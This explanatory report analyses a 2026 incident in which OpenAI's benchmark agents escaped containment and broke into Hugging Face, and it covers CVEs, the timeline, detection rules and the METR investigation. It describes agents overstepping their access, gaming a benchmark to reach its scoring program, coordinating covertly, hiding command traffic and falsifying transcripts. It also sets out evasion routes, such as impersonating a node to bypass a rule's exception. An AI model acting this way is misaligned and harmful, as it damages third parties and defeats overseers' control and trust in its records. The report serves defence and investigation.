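The exposed application on Modal ran CyberGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent went there hoping that an earlier test had left behind a solution to its own task. It found none but kept the access, which the agents then used as a base. Hugging Face would have seen traffic from a cloud provider that many legitimate developers use, so blocking Modal altogether would have been a poor defence.

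### Eight flaws or nine?

On 27 July, JFrog identified the package server as a copy of its product Artifactory that OpenAI ran itself. JFrog had OpenAI's private reports of the flaws and the source code to test them against, but it did not say which flaws the agents had used.

Two counts of the vulnerabilities soon circulated. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, found eight CVEs credited to OpenAI staff in the release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15, the fixed version. ToolsLib (2026), relaying a report from the news site BleepingComputer, also gave eight. But the OECD's *AI Models Discover Critical Software Vulnerabilities, Raising Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, stated that OpenAI's models had identified nine.

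JFrog's advisory table explains most of the difference. JFrog published 13 Artifactory CVEs on 27 July. Version 7.161.15 fixed nine of them, and lower-numbered versions fixed the other four. OpenAI's staff apparently received credit for eight of the nine. The table does not name the finders, so the count of eight relies on people who read the release notes.

We can't tell from either number how many flaws the agents exploited. OpenAI's August report describes four kinds of weakness the agents used in Artifactory but gives a CVE for only one. Two of the others seem to match flaws that JFrog describes.

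| Weakness the agents used | Probable CVE | One of the nine? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty signature check when renewing a login token (26 June) | CVE-2026-65616, from the description | No, JFrog fixed it in 7.146.27 |
| Server-side request forgery, which gave them internet access (again from 8 July) | Unknown; several fit | Three of the candidates are |
| Swapping a trusted container image in the server's cache (from 9 July) | CVE-2026-66384, named by OpenAI | No, JFrog published it on 12 August |
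| Unsafe handling of data inside a software package (13 July) | CVE-2026-65617, from the description | Yes |

The most important flaw for Hugging Face was the one that let the agents onto the internet, and it still has no confirmed CVE. In July, it-daily questioned why OpenAI was writing about one zero-day and JFrog about several. The accounts differed because OpenAI had described only the escape, while the agents had also attacked the same server in other ways.

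An administrator who only wants to be safe can install the newest version without identifying the flaw, but someone searching old logs for the same trick has to guess which flaw to look for. JFrog's entries narrow the search to three of the nine flaws, which concern how Artifactory fetches packages for Terraform, Ansible and Cargo, three common developer tools. According to the release notes, as relayed by ToolsLib, an attacker could chain the flaws into a critical attack if the owner had switched on Anonymous Access, which is off by default. OpenAI mentions that parts of its server's cache were readable without a login, so the setting may have been on there.

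The July release did not fix every flaw. JFrog published 25 more Artifactory CVEs on 12 August. An OpenAI employee found at least one of them, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-68753* (2026), but the security-testing company NetSPI found two others, so the whole batch should not be counted as a result of the incident. Anyone who stopped at 7.161.15 also remained exposed to CVE-2026-82329, which prompted the Canadian warning in September and was fixed by JFrog in 7.161.20.

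On 5 August JFrog wrote that OpenAI had been running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, but did not say which event it meant. OpenAI had reported the first flaw to JFrog on 6 July, and JFrog's first CVE entries related to the incident are dated three weeks later. A fix may have been available before its CVE was published. Even so, a quick fix for OpenAI, the customer that found the problem, does not mean that other users of the software were warned quickly.

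### How the two investigations met

On 5 August OpenAI presented its own reconstruction at Black Hat, a large security conference. It now included events that no outsider could have seen, such as earlier trouble during training and a later attack by the agents on OpenAI's own systems. JFrog, commenting on the talk, put the computing used for the whole chain at 3 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour). Few criminals could pay for that much computing, although the figure presumably includes many failed attempts.

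*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) used the video of the talk to set out what had happened inside OpenAI. Willison's favourite detail was that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

According to OpenAI's August report, the company contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool warned of unusual activity by accounts connected with OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and began shutting the test down, but saw no link with Hugging Face.

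The investigators then found that the agents had stored files in someone's account on an outside service, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The agents had got into the account with a password or key that was already public. The files contained the Hugging Face credentials that led OpenAI to contact Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face then reported that it had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

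The credentials alone were not conclusive, because two intruders can steal the same password. OpenAI writes only that the match made it "possible" that both companies were investigating one incident. The shared account made this much more likely. The hostname connected Hugging Face's evidence to a particular machine at OpenAI, which is hard to explain unless the incidents were the same. It isn't public when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname, or whether it would have recognised the owner without the call.

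The 19 July alert concerned the agents' separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, not the Hugging Face intrusion, and came almost six days after the last action in Hugging Face's timeline. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the later attack, but OpenAI had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from Hugging Face's disclosure, and connected the two only by comparing evidence with the company.

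This worked because both companies had kept exact records. But OpenAI hasn't published the account name or identified Organization 1, so a third company could not search its own logs for the same traces. It would have to wait for OpenAI to contact it, as OpenAI says it is doing with the owners of affected services.

### The route into Hugging Face

The report of 26 August connected the parts of the story. OpenAI had its server logs, the agents' messages to one another and their written reasoning, and it had hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check the main findings. The dated events below come from that report and begin just after OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Before restarting them, OpenAI had rebuilt the Artifactory server because of earlier trouble with agents.

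| Time (UTC) | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached a public website through the rebuilt Artifactory server |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Ran code in the exposed application on Modal |
| 9 July, 20:16 | Gained full interactive control of that application's container |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Made a Hugging Face server reveal its own secrets |
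| 11 July, 16:07 | Ran a first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, 22:59 | Connected the Modal launchpad to Hugging Face's private network |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Downloaded private source code |

The 14 tokens belonged to Hugging Face users who had accidentally exposed them. The tokens let the agents upload datasets, as any user can. Hugging Face's servers open uploaded datasets automatically, so the malicious files reached the company's production machines. The first file leaked the server's secrets, and 26 minutes later those secrets were on a message board that the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's Artifactory server. From then on, an agent working on a different test could continue where another had stopped.

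After the agents learned to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, they sent new commands through a public Hugging Face dataset. A small program on each hijacked server checked the dataset every five seconds for commands and uploaded the results there. To anyone watching the network, this looked like a Hugging Face server connecting to Hugging Face. The agents eventually ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers.

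They then moved from single servers to the systems that control them. They used one server's credentials to gain full control of the underlying machine, and collected more credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the staff messaging system. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one isolated program to having administrator-level access across several clusters. OpenAI describes the weaknesses in Hugging Face's dataset software as zero-days, while Hugging Face, in a passage that Willison quotes, wrote that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Both descriptions can be right, because nobody had reported these particular flaws, but leaked files, template injection and credentials that grant too much access are familiar problems.

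OpenAI could also see which agents were carrying out the attack. From the launchpad, it looked like the work of a single agent, and Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent". Redwood Research, which investigated the agents' behaviour with METR, counted roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The unreleased model carried out most of the main break-in. Separate agents running GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

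The agents' messages help explain why they kept going. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Many agents had already worked out the answer they were supposed to find from the benchmark's published code, but they carried on because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the days of effort at Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

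The August report also lets readers check Hugging Face's July statement that it had verified its published software was clean. OpenAI found that on 13 July an agent had changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, opened a draft proposal to merge the change, and set off an automated job that contacted an outside address. The proposal was closed and the branch deleted before the agent's code could go into a release. OpenAI does not say whether Hugging Face did this or the agent did it to cover its tracks.

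## How does a published account become a detection rule?

Elastic's research team, Elastic Security Labs, worked only from the public accounts. Its analysis goes through the intrusion stage by stage and ends by listing 52 detection rules that customers can switch on. Another firm was citing the analysis by 31 July, four days after Hugging Face published its timeline. Other defenders can follow the same procedure with other products, though some steps are much more reliable than others.

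### From a story to a list of rules

Elastic first extracted the intruder's actions from the public accounts and arranged them by stage: taking over a worker (a program that processes uploaded datasets), stealing credentials, moving into other clusters and communicating with the outside. It then labelled the intrusion with ATT&CK techniques, identified the telemetry that would record each action, and picked rules from its catalogue that search this telemetry. The table gives five examples. Elastic lists the techniques separately from the rules, so the table's pairings are only the closest fit.

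| What the intruder did | ATT&CK technique | Telemetry | Elastic's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran commands from a dataset worker | T1059.004, Unix Shell | Records of programs starting | Suspicious Child Execution via Web Server |
| Collected passwords and keys from the worker's settings | T1552, Unsecured Credentials | Records of programs and files | Environment Variable Secret Collection |
| Explored the cluster | T1613, Container and Resource Discovery | Kubernetes audit log | Kubernetes Multi-Resource Discovery |
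| Used a server's cloud identity from elsewhere | T1078, Valid Accounts | CloudTrail, Amazon's log of account activity | AWS EC2 Role GetCallerIdentity from New Source AS Organization |
| Exchanged commands and results through public websites | T1071, Application Layer Protocol | Records of domain lookups | DNS Request to Suspicious File Upload/Download Service |

How much defenders can extract from an account depends on how much detail the victim publishes. Hugging Face's first statement mentioned stolen credentials only in general terms, but the 27 July timeline named the agent's individual requests to Kubernetes and Amazon, each of which leaves its own kind of log entry. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI published a full list of the software involved, so Elastic warns that the program names in its advice, such as `bash` and `curl`, are only examples.

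The public accounts also contain clues that Elastic's rules don't use. Before the agent got in, it tried to make a worker fetch an internal Amazon address that returns a server's credentials. Hatagale reports in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, an analysis for the penetration-testing company SecureLayer7, that Hugging Face's software refused with the message "not an hf path". Users presumably mistype paths often, but a dataset rarely points to this address by accident. An alert on the refusal might have come before any in the table. Elastic could hardly ship such a rule to its customers because the message is specific to Hugging Face's software, but Hugging Face could write one for itself.

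Labelling an intrusion with ATT&CK techniques is inexact. Elastic lists eight entries for this one and Hatagale lists 20, but only three appear in both lists. The lists mostly describe the same events at different levels of detail. For example, Elastic lists "Unsecured Credentials", while Hatagale lists three subdivisions of it. For the commands sent through public websites, he chose "Web Service" where Elastic chose "Application Layer Protocol". Both choices are defensible, but a defender who searches for T1611, "Escape to Host", will find Hatagale's account and miss Elastic's. He also points out that no entry is a good fit for the way the agent kept reinfecting short-lived machines without installing anything permanent on them.

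Elastic describes most of these rules as production rules that already cover this kind of behaviour, rather than new ones written in response to the incident. Its analysis therefore mainly helps customers who haven't enabled them decide which ones to turn on and which logs to collect.

Some of the recommendations, however, fit the incident poorly. Eight of the 52 rules concern generative AI programs on a company's own machines, such as a coding assistant that opens sensitive files. At Hugging Face, the model ran elsewhere and only its commands reached the company's machines, so these rules would probably have matched nothing. They make more sense for a company worried about its own agents, as OpenAI had reason to be.

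### Four outcomes

Elastic recommends keeping rules for four outcomes enabled, even when the program responsible is one the company normally trusts:

- A worker or web service starts a command shell, a download tool or a decoder.
- Someone collects credentials from a program's settings, from files or by searching for them.
- Someone uses those credentials, for example to log in from a new place or read secrets.
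- A recently created program, or one connected with generative AI, contacts an unusual destination, often after encoding data.

These outcomes last longer than fixed indicators because the agent kept changing everything else. It did not run its own command server. noze reports that it used more than a hundred single-use addresses on a public service that records whatever is sent to it, as well as text-sharing sites, file hosts and public datasets. The agent packaged its messages the same way for every channel, so it could switch to another when one closed. Blocking entire sites would have disrupted legitimate users, and domain-reputation filters would have let the traffic through.

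Searching for suspicious text would not have worked much better. Because the agent disguised its data, a simple scan of the logs found only about a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face later recovered with the agent's key.

Some of these rules work better than others. An intruder has to present a stolen credential to a system to use it, and the system's owner can log that. A rule that flags traffic to unusual destinations is easier to evade. One hijacked Hugging Face server fetched its commands from a dataset on Hugging Face, which is about as ordinary a destination as that server could have. The same traffic from a bank's payment server would stand out, so the value of this rule depends on who uses it.

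Elastic also prefers rules that detect a single outcome to rules that require a sequence of events, such as a program encoding data and then opening a connection. Sequence rules raise fewer false alarms, but an intruder can evade them by changing the order or waiting between steps.

### One rule in full

A program that runs in Kubernetes usually finds its service-account token in a file. An intruder who takes over the program can read that file, and Elastic's *Service Account Token or Certificate Read Detected via Defend for Containers* (2026) is a rule that detects this. But the intruder can also use the TokenRequest API, a standard Kubernetes function, to request a new token from the cluster, possibly for a more powerful account. This doesn't open a file on the hijacked machine, so the request appears only in the Kubernetes audit log.

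Elastic's *Kubernetes Service Account Token Created via TokenRequest API* (2026), a rule that dates from 5 May, raises an alert when an entry in that log meets four conditions:

| Field in the log entry | Condition |
|---|---|
| Action | `create` |
| Kind of object | `serviceaccounts` |
| Part of the object | `token` |
| Caller | Any name that matches none of 15 exceptions |

By default, Elastic runs the rule every five minutes on the last six minutes of logs, and creates at most 100 alerts each time.

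The rule has exceptions because Kubernetes itself constantly makes the same request. Each server (node) in a cluster runs a program called the kubelet, which renews the tokens of the software there before they expire. If 300 programs have tokens that last an hour, their kubelets make at least 300 requests an hour, or 7,200 a day. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* predicts that a security team would mute a rule without exceptions "inside a day". Elastic therefore ignores callers whose names begin with `system:node:`, the prefix kubelets use, as well as various Kubernetes and cloud-provider components.

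This exception would probably have hidden the Hugging Face intruder. According to trackr.live, the agent took a node's credentials from Amazon's metadata service, the internal address it had failed to reach earlier, and logged in to the cluster as that node. It then requested tokens for the storage driver, an add-on that connects disks to programs, and received tokens that lasted 24 hours. In the audit log, the caller's name would have begun with `system:node:`. Elastic recommends the rule for this intrusion without mentioning the problem, and the version last updated on 6 October still has the exception.

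trackr.live produced its post with several AI models and a final human review, which is a reason to check it, but on this point the evidence is easy to compare. noze also reports that the agent impersonated a node before requesting the tokens, and Elastic publishes the rule's full text. Because the text is public, any reader can find the gap, which is a real advantage over products that keep their rules secret.

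The rule should still catch a simpler attack, where an intruder uses a hijacked program's own account to request a token for another account. Here the false alarms come from software a company has added itself, such as tools that deploy new versions automatically. Elastic's *Azure AKS Service Account Token Created via TokenRequest API* (2026), a version for Microsoft's cloud, has the best advice on tuning. A team should record which accounts normally make these requests, check them, and exclude each verified account by name. Excluding every name that begins with `system:` would be quicker but also hide requests from hijacked programs.

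Small choices make the two versions behave differently. The general rule ignores `masterclient`, but in its Azure guidance, Elastic treats a request from that account, which has full control of the cluster, as especially worrying. The Azure rule matches only successful requests, while the general rule does not check the result, even though its guidance describes the alert as a sign of success. Elastic also files the same act under different ATT&CK techniques, T1552.007 in one version and T1528 in the other. The Azure rule may raise two alerts for a single request if a customer collects both available audit logs.

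trackr.live suggests catching an intruder who poses as a node by alerting when a node requests a token for an account that no program on that node uses. This alert needs an up-to-date list of which programs run on each node, and trackr.live warns that such lists can stop updating without anyone noticing. Even with a current list, the alert might have missed the intruder in this incident, because storage drivers usually run on every node and the stolen identity therefore probably belonged to a node with a program that used the account.

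trackr.live also suggests checking whether the requested token lasts longer than company policy allows. That looks more promising against a 24-hour token, at least where tokens normally last an hour. But the log contains the requested lifetime only if the cluster records the contents of such requests, and a basic audit setting records just who asked for what.

A team can test the rule without Hugging Face's logs. It can first check that audit logging is on, because Amazon's Kubernetes service leaves it off by default and charges for storing the logs. In a spare cluster, the team can then request a token as an ordinary user and as a program's service account, and should get an alert for each within a few minutes. It can leave the cluster running for a day to confirm that routine renewals raise no alerts. Finally, it can request a token with a node's credentials. Elastic's exceptions should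 suppress that alert, so the team will need another rule for that case. It is also worth running the condition over a few weeks of old production logs and counting the callers that match before the rule starts paging people.

Defenders who missed the token request could still have detected the intrusion from the agent's next two actions. It checked what its new identities were allowed to do in Kubernetes, then created a container with full privileges and access to the server's own disk. Elastic recommends rules for both actions. Dashboards, security scanners and deployment tools also routinely check permissions, so trackr.live advises watching these checks for a few weeks before setting an alert. The privileged container is a better signal because few ordinary programs need to control a whole server.

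### 163 actions an hour

Hugging Face's daily counts add up to 17,613 actions. The first and last counts each cover less than 24 hours because the campaign began partway through one day and ended partway through another.

| Date | Actions | Hours | Actions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21.5 | 175 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 24 | 47 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 24 | 320 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 24 | 162 |
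| 13 July | 1,130 | 14.2 | 79 |
| Whole campaign | 17,613 | 107.8 | 163 |

On 11 July the agent acted about once every 11 seconds on average. That rate counts actions rather than alerts, and many of the actions happened on the Modal launchpad, where Hugging Face had no monitoring. The security company Miggo counts 2,911 direct command executions among all the agent's actions, or 27 an hour. If each command had raised one alert that took an analyst ten minutes to review, every hour of the attack would have created four and a half hours of work. That is an upper estimate for the commands, because some of them also ran on the launchpad, but it leaves out the alerts a company gets on a normal day.

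Grouping alerts by machine would be far more effective than grouping similar actions. Hugging Face's roughly 6,280 groups of similar actions contain 2.8 actions each on average, which still leaves 58 groups an hour. The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, so alerts from those servers would fit into at most 41 cases. Elastic has a rule that collects the alerts from one machine and asks a language model whether they form an attack, but it requires a recent version of Elastic's software and a language model that Elastic hosts.

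Even with 41 cases, an analyst would not see the connection between them. The agents used stolen credentials to move from server to server, so it makes sense to group alerts by credential as well. *Every credential was a read*, by the identity security vendor Delinea, summarizes how the agent gained full control in twelve steps. In ten of them it read something, and in the other two it made a token from what it had read. An analyst can understand a case of that length in a few minutes.

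Grouping alerts is not enough if nobody sees the result. Hugging Face's alert-sorting system connected the signals of the intrusion but, according to Miggo's and trackr.live's accounts of the 27 July timeline, did not give the alert a high enough priority to call the on-call team. noze instead blames a lack of correlation, which fits Hugging Face's own statements less well. The company lost time because of a setting that controlled who was called, and a company with excellent detection rules can make the same mistake.

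### Signs of an automated attacker

Hugging Face's responders noticed behavior that suggested the intruder was software rather than a careful person, and Elastic collected these observations. The intruder repeated actions that had already succeeded, sometimes within seconds, perhaps because parallel agents lacked information about each other's actions or because one agent had lost track of its own work. It followed skilful attacks with malformed or pointless commands. It also searched for terms from a benchmark, took routes no human would choose, and left encryption keys behind.

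Each habit has innocent explanations. Ordinary software often retries a request when the reply is slow, two copies of a scheduled job can easily do the same work twice, and engineers mistype commands. A human intruder with a buggy script could also show several of the signs, and a better agent might show none. The benchmark terms were strong evidence here only because these agents were taking that test. A criminal's agent would have no reason to use them. All the signs come from a single intrusion, and Elastic gives no figures for how often they appear on a normal day.

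Elastic therefore advises using them as context for other alerts and never to block anything automatically. They may help more with the response. If a stolen credential appears in several places within seconds, the team should expect the attacker to replace whatever it loses. The Hugging Face agents kept containers running on eleven nodes and restarted them automatically, so deleting the containers one at a time would have achieved nothing.

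### The SANS diary and other firms' rules

*When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a short practitioner note for the SANS Internet Storm Center, draws very different lessons from the incident and contains no detection rules. It advises companies to isolate any system in which agents run code, as they would a machine for studying malware; to give machine accounts few privileges and short-lived credentials; and to test their investigation tools on real attack data before an emergency.

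Its best example is another case, in which the security firm Check Point showed that ChatGPT's code sandbox blocked web traffic but allowed domain lookups. A program in the sandbox could use these lookups to send out data hidden in the domain names and to receive commands. OpenAI fixed this on 20 February 2026, and nobody is known to have exploited it. Readers can apply the lesson without Elastic's products by checking which kinds of traffic can leave a sandbox that supposedly has no internet access. Such a check might also have prompted someone to look harder at OpenAI's package server.

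The diary also tells readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until someone independent confirms it, since a story about an escaped model advertises the model's capability. That caution was reasonable in July, but the diary's practical advice would be just as sound if OpenAI had exaggerated. Its sourcing is a more practical problem. The diary relies on the first statements from Hugging Face and OpenAI, so it repeats Hugging Face's early mistake of describing the file-leaking flaw as a way to run code. The diary's advice about machine accounts would need more work to become a rule, because it doesn't specify a log or a threshold.

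Miggo disagrees with Elastic about which event deserves an alert. Data-processing software often starts a shell for legitimate reasons, such as converting a file, so Miggo argues that a shell is only grounds for suspicion. Its product monitors the application from inside and raises an alert when the code that fills in a text template starts a new program, which healthy software has almost no reason to do. This is a more precise signal for the flaw that let the agents run commands at Hugging Face. But it covers less, because the agents also leaked files without starting any program. It also requires a company to install Miggo's software in each application it wants to protect.

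Security Arsenal's *Defending AI Infrastructure* (2026) shows how turning an account into a rule can go wrong. The firm cites Elastic and offers three rules in Sigma, an open format that defenders can translate for many products. Elastic had written that the agent's command channel was "self-migrating", meaning it moved between public websites. Security Arsenal took this to mean malware that copies itself from one process to another. It wrote a rule to detect programs that copy their own files, a behaviour that none of the companies involved had reported.

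Two of the three rules also lack the label for their identifier, and one contains a stray character, so a team would have to fix them before use. The rule for shells started by Python or similar programs is closer to what happened, but it lists only debugging by engineers as a source of false alarms. If Miggo is right about how often workers start shells, the rule would raise so many false alarms at a busy company that the company would soon switch it off.

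### Has anyone tested these rules?

Elastic's replay of the intrusion used mock data to demonstrate Attack Discovery, a feature that combines alerts into a single account of an attack. The replay shows that the feature can assemble a coherent account from suitable alerts. It provides little evidence about whether the rules would have raised those alerts at Hugging Face, because Elastic built the data from the same public accounts it had used to choose the rules. Elastic does not claim complete coverage, and it excludes some of the variations the agent tried, as well as agents built specifically to evade its rules. Elastic also has a product to sell, so publishing an analysis that found its rules inadequate would have been awkward.

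Miggo went further by testing one step of the attack. It built a small web service with the same kind of template flaw, attacked it with the same kind of code, and reports that an existing rule recognised the attack without changes. With blocking enabled, the injected command failed and the service kept running. The exploit and the program were real, but Miggo designed the program, knew what was coming and gave no rate of false alarms. Mitiga's *Hugging Face Agentic Attack* describes a similar exercise, in which the company modelled the attack against its own platform and assessed the results itself.

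Hatagale proposes a better measure, in which a company replays the intrusion, notes the number of the action at which its first alert appears, and checks whether the same rule also goes off during an ordinary day's work. An alert at action 4,000 is much more useful than one at action 11,000. He suggests using the replay that Hugging Face released, but Hugging Face describes this as a visualisation with representative commands, and removed or altered the hostnames and indicators. A detection rule therefore can't be run on it as it would be on a log. Someone would have to run the commands again in a monitored cluster.

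*Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the AI security company HiddenLayer, offers the best public lead on realistic test material. HiddenLayer found two public repositories that the agent was using to pass files, and retrieved 510 of the 547 objects in them. They include source code for dozens of the agent's tools and four different programs for controlling hijacked machines. Running these tools in an isolated cluster would produce real telemetry and show which rules detect them. Measuring how often the same rules raise false alarms would also require logs from a company's normal operations. Hugging Face has logs of both the attack and its normal operations, but none of these tests used them.

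## What can outside investigators learn inside a lab?

Elastic and the other security firms could see only the commands the Hugging Face intruder ran. The agents' written reasoning and their messages to one another were on OpenAI's systems, and in late July OpenAI let three outsiders read them. METR published the findings on 26 August, alongside OpenAI's own report. METR's report gives defenders few specific traces to search for, but it changed the public account of how many agents took part, what they were after and why the attack faded.

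### Three people and seven questions

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's suggestion, whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

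None of the seven covers how well either company's defences worked. METR relied on the timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the break-in, so its report is much stronger evidence about the agents' behaviour than about the flaws they exploited.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of credits to analyse the data. This is a fairly small conflict of interest because METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months, according to its own funding update. METR depends far more on labs' willingness to give it access than on free credits.

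The investigators were originally due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 August and 15–16 August, for six days in all. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They met the same obstacle as Hugging Face's responders when the safety filters on GPT-5.6 Sol interfered with their analysis of hacking. OpenAI gave them a version without the filters, which METR calls crucial to the work.

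### What the agents' messages added

METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the improvised message board joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. The ones that found the board had usually received a task that was impossible to solve in the permitted way, which is true of roughly 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs. They looked for a way to cheat and noticed one another's activity on the package server.

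After one agent made a Hugging Face server leak its files and another did the same, others joined quickly. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board took part, and a few became coordinators who assigned others to separate parts of the attack. This makes it more likely that the repeated actions Elastic described came from parallel agents rather than from one agent losing track of its work. Once an agent posted a stolen credential, hundreds of others could use it, so a victim that sees one credential misused should replace every credential the intruder could have read alongside it.

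The messages also suggest that one of Hugging Face's ordinary controls worked. On 10 July the agents tried to open their own accounts, and Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. OpenAI told METR that it had not seen any agent open one successfully. The agents got in with tokens that real users had leaked, so the lesson for similar platforms is to search public data for their users' tokens and cancel any they find, as well as to screen new accounts.

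Defenders who run AI agents can also learn from how the message board worked. The agents wrote their messages as the names of new directories in the package server's cache, which required only the minimal permissions needed to install software. OpenAI later recovered about 1.2 million such entries, nearly all of them fragments of files. The agents started each name with "zz", but another group of agents could easily choose a different prefix. Defenders would do better to look for accounts that should only be downloading packages but are creating thousands of new names.

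A company also should not expect its agents to report one another. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hijacked account, although it had found the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

### Why they attacked and why they stopped

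To find out what the agents sought from Hugging Face, METR had a language model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, so most sought both. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring program for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. The investigators did not have time to check the labels and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. Hugging Face's guess that the intruder sought the test's solutions was therefore right but incomplete. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them.

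What an agent writes about its motives is still imperfect evidence. In July, Anthropic said that Claude attacked real companies because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said it believed. By then it had re-run its models from various points in the incidents, with the evidence changed, to see whether they behaved differently. The investigators at OpenAI couldn't do this, because OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. They could read that the agents worried about the scoring program, but couldn't test whether the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if they had known that the program never checked their methods.

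The investigation also raises questions about how the attack ended. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. All eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators were gone by early that day. The investigators suspect that some outside process shut the agents down, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face's count of actions fell by about half between 11 and 12 July, which is consistent with many agents stopping.

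The agents that remained were still dangerous enough to download private source code, but Hugging Face's responders never had to expel the swarm at full strength. They locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. This case therefore does not show that the same response would stop 700 agents whose coordinators were still running.

The outside investigation provides a useful check on the order of events. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In METR's tests, the typical error was about 12 seconds, though the worst was about nine hours. METR's times for the discovery of the Hugging Face tokens, the first leak of files and the first command on a Hugging Face server are all within ten minutes of OpenAI's. The accounts differ on the number of tokens. METR writes that the agent quickly found two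 that worked, while OpenAI counts 14, perhaps because the agent found more as it kept looking. The matching times are only partial confirmation, since both accounts rest on OpenAI's data and OpenAI drew on METR's work.

### How they tested for missing data

Investigators who rely on a company for their evidence need a way to tell whether the company has left anything out. METR had both the messages on the board and the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, so it could pick a message at random and search the transcripts for its author. If it couldn't find the author, that would mean a transcript was missing.

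On the first visit OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts, and later about 200 more, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit the investigators drew 100 random messages, of which 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack, and could trace only three of those to their sources. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and could trace 25% of them. Allowing for sources that the search had missed, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, which means the investigators had lacked most of it during their first two visits.

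OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler rule, which was that the agent had used the main message board. The investigators drew another 100 messages and got these results:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found no author | 1 |

METR concludes that the agents in its final set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that it holds a bit over 90% of that activity. The first figure is slightly too confident, because a sample of 100 with one miss can't rule out a gap of 4 or 5%, but a slightly lower figure would not change much.

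More seriously, the test starts from messages on the main board, so it can't reveal an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting there. Agents also exchanged files through an outside service and through Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through its package server. METR found this estimate plausible but did not examine it closely.

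The investigators got the fuller data partly by being open about what they lacked. They could not demand the transcripts, but they could decline to vouch for an incomplete set. After the first visit, they offered OpenAI a choice between providing broader data and publishing sooner with the gaps clearly described, and OpenAI chose to publish sooner. In their second draft, they warned that they might be missing important events. OpenAI confirmed the problem with its own test and invited them back.

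### Records within the agents' reach

The fuller data also showed that agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments.

METR found no sign of larger-scale falsification, but says that skilful enough falsification might not show in the transcripts. Agents might also have altered the message board undetected before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, since by 19 July they had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran the package server. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never saw them succeed, and could think of little reason for agents to alter the board. However, they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy was made.

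Companies that run AI agents should therefore send a second copy of their logs, in real time, to a system that the agent can't change even with stolen credentials. If the only record is on a machine the agent can take over, investigators may be reading a version the agent has altered. They can also check the agent's transcript against the victim's logs, since an agent that altered its own transcript would also have to alter Hugging Face's record of the same request. In a related recommendation in October, METR urged companies to protect the tools that observe AI agents as security-critical infrastructure.

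### Relying on a model that took part

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so the three investigators could not have read them in six days. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were instances of the same model.

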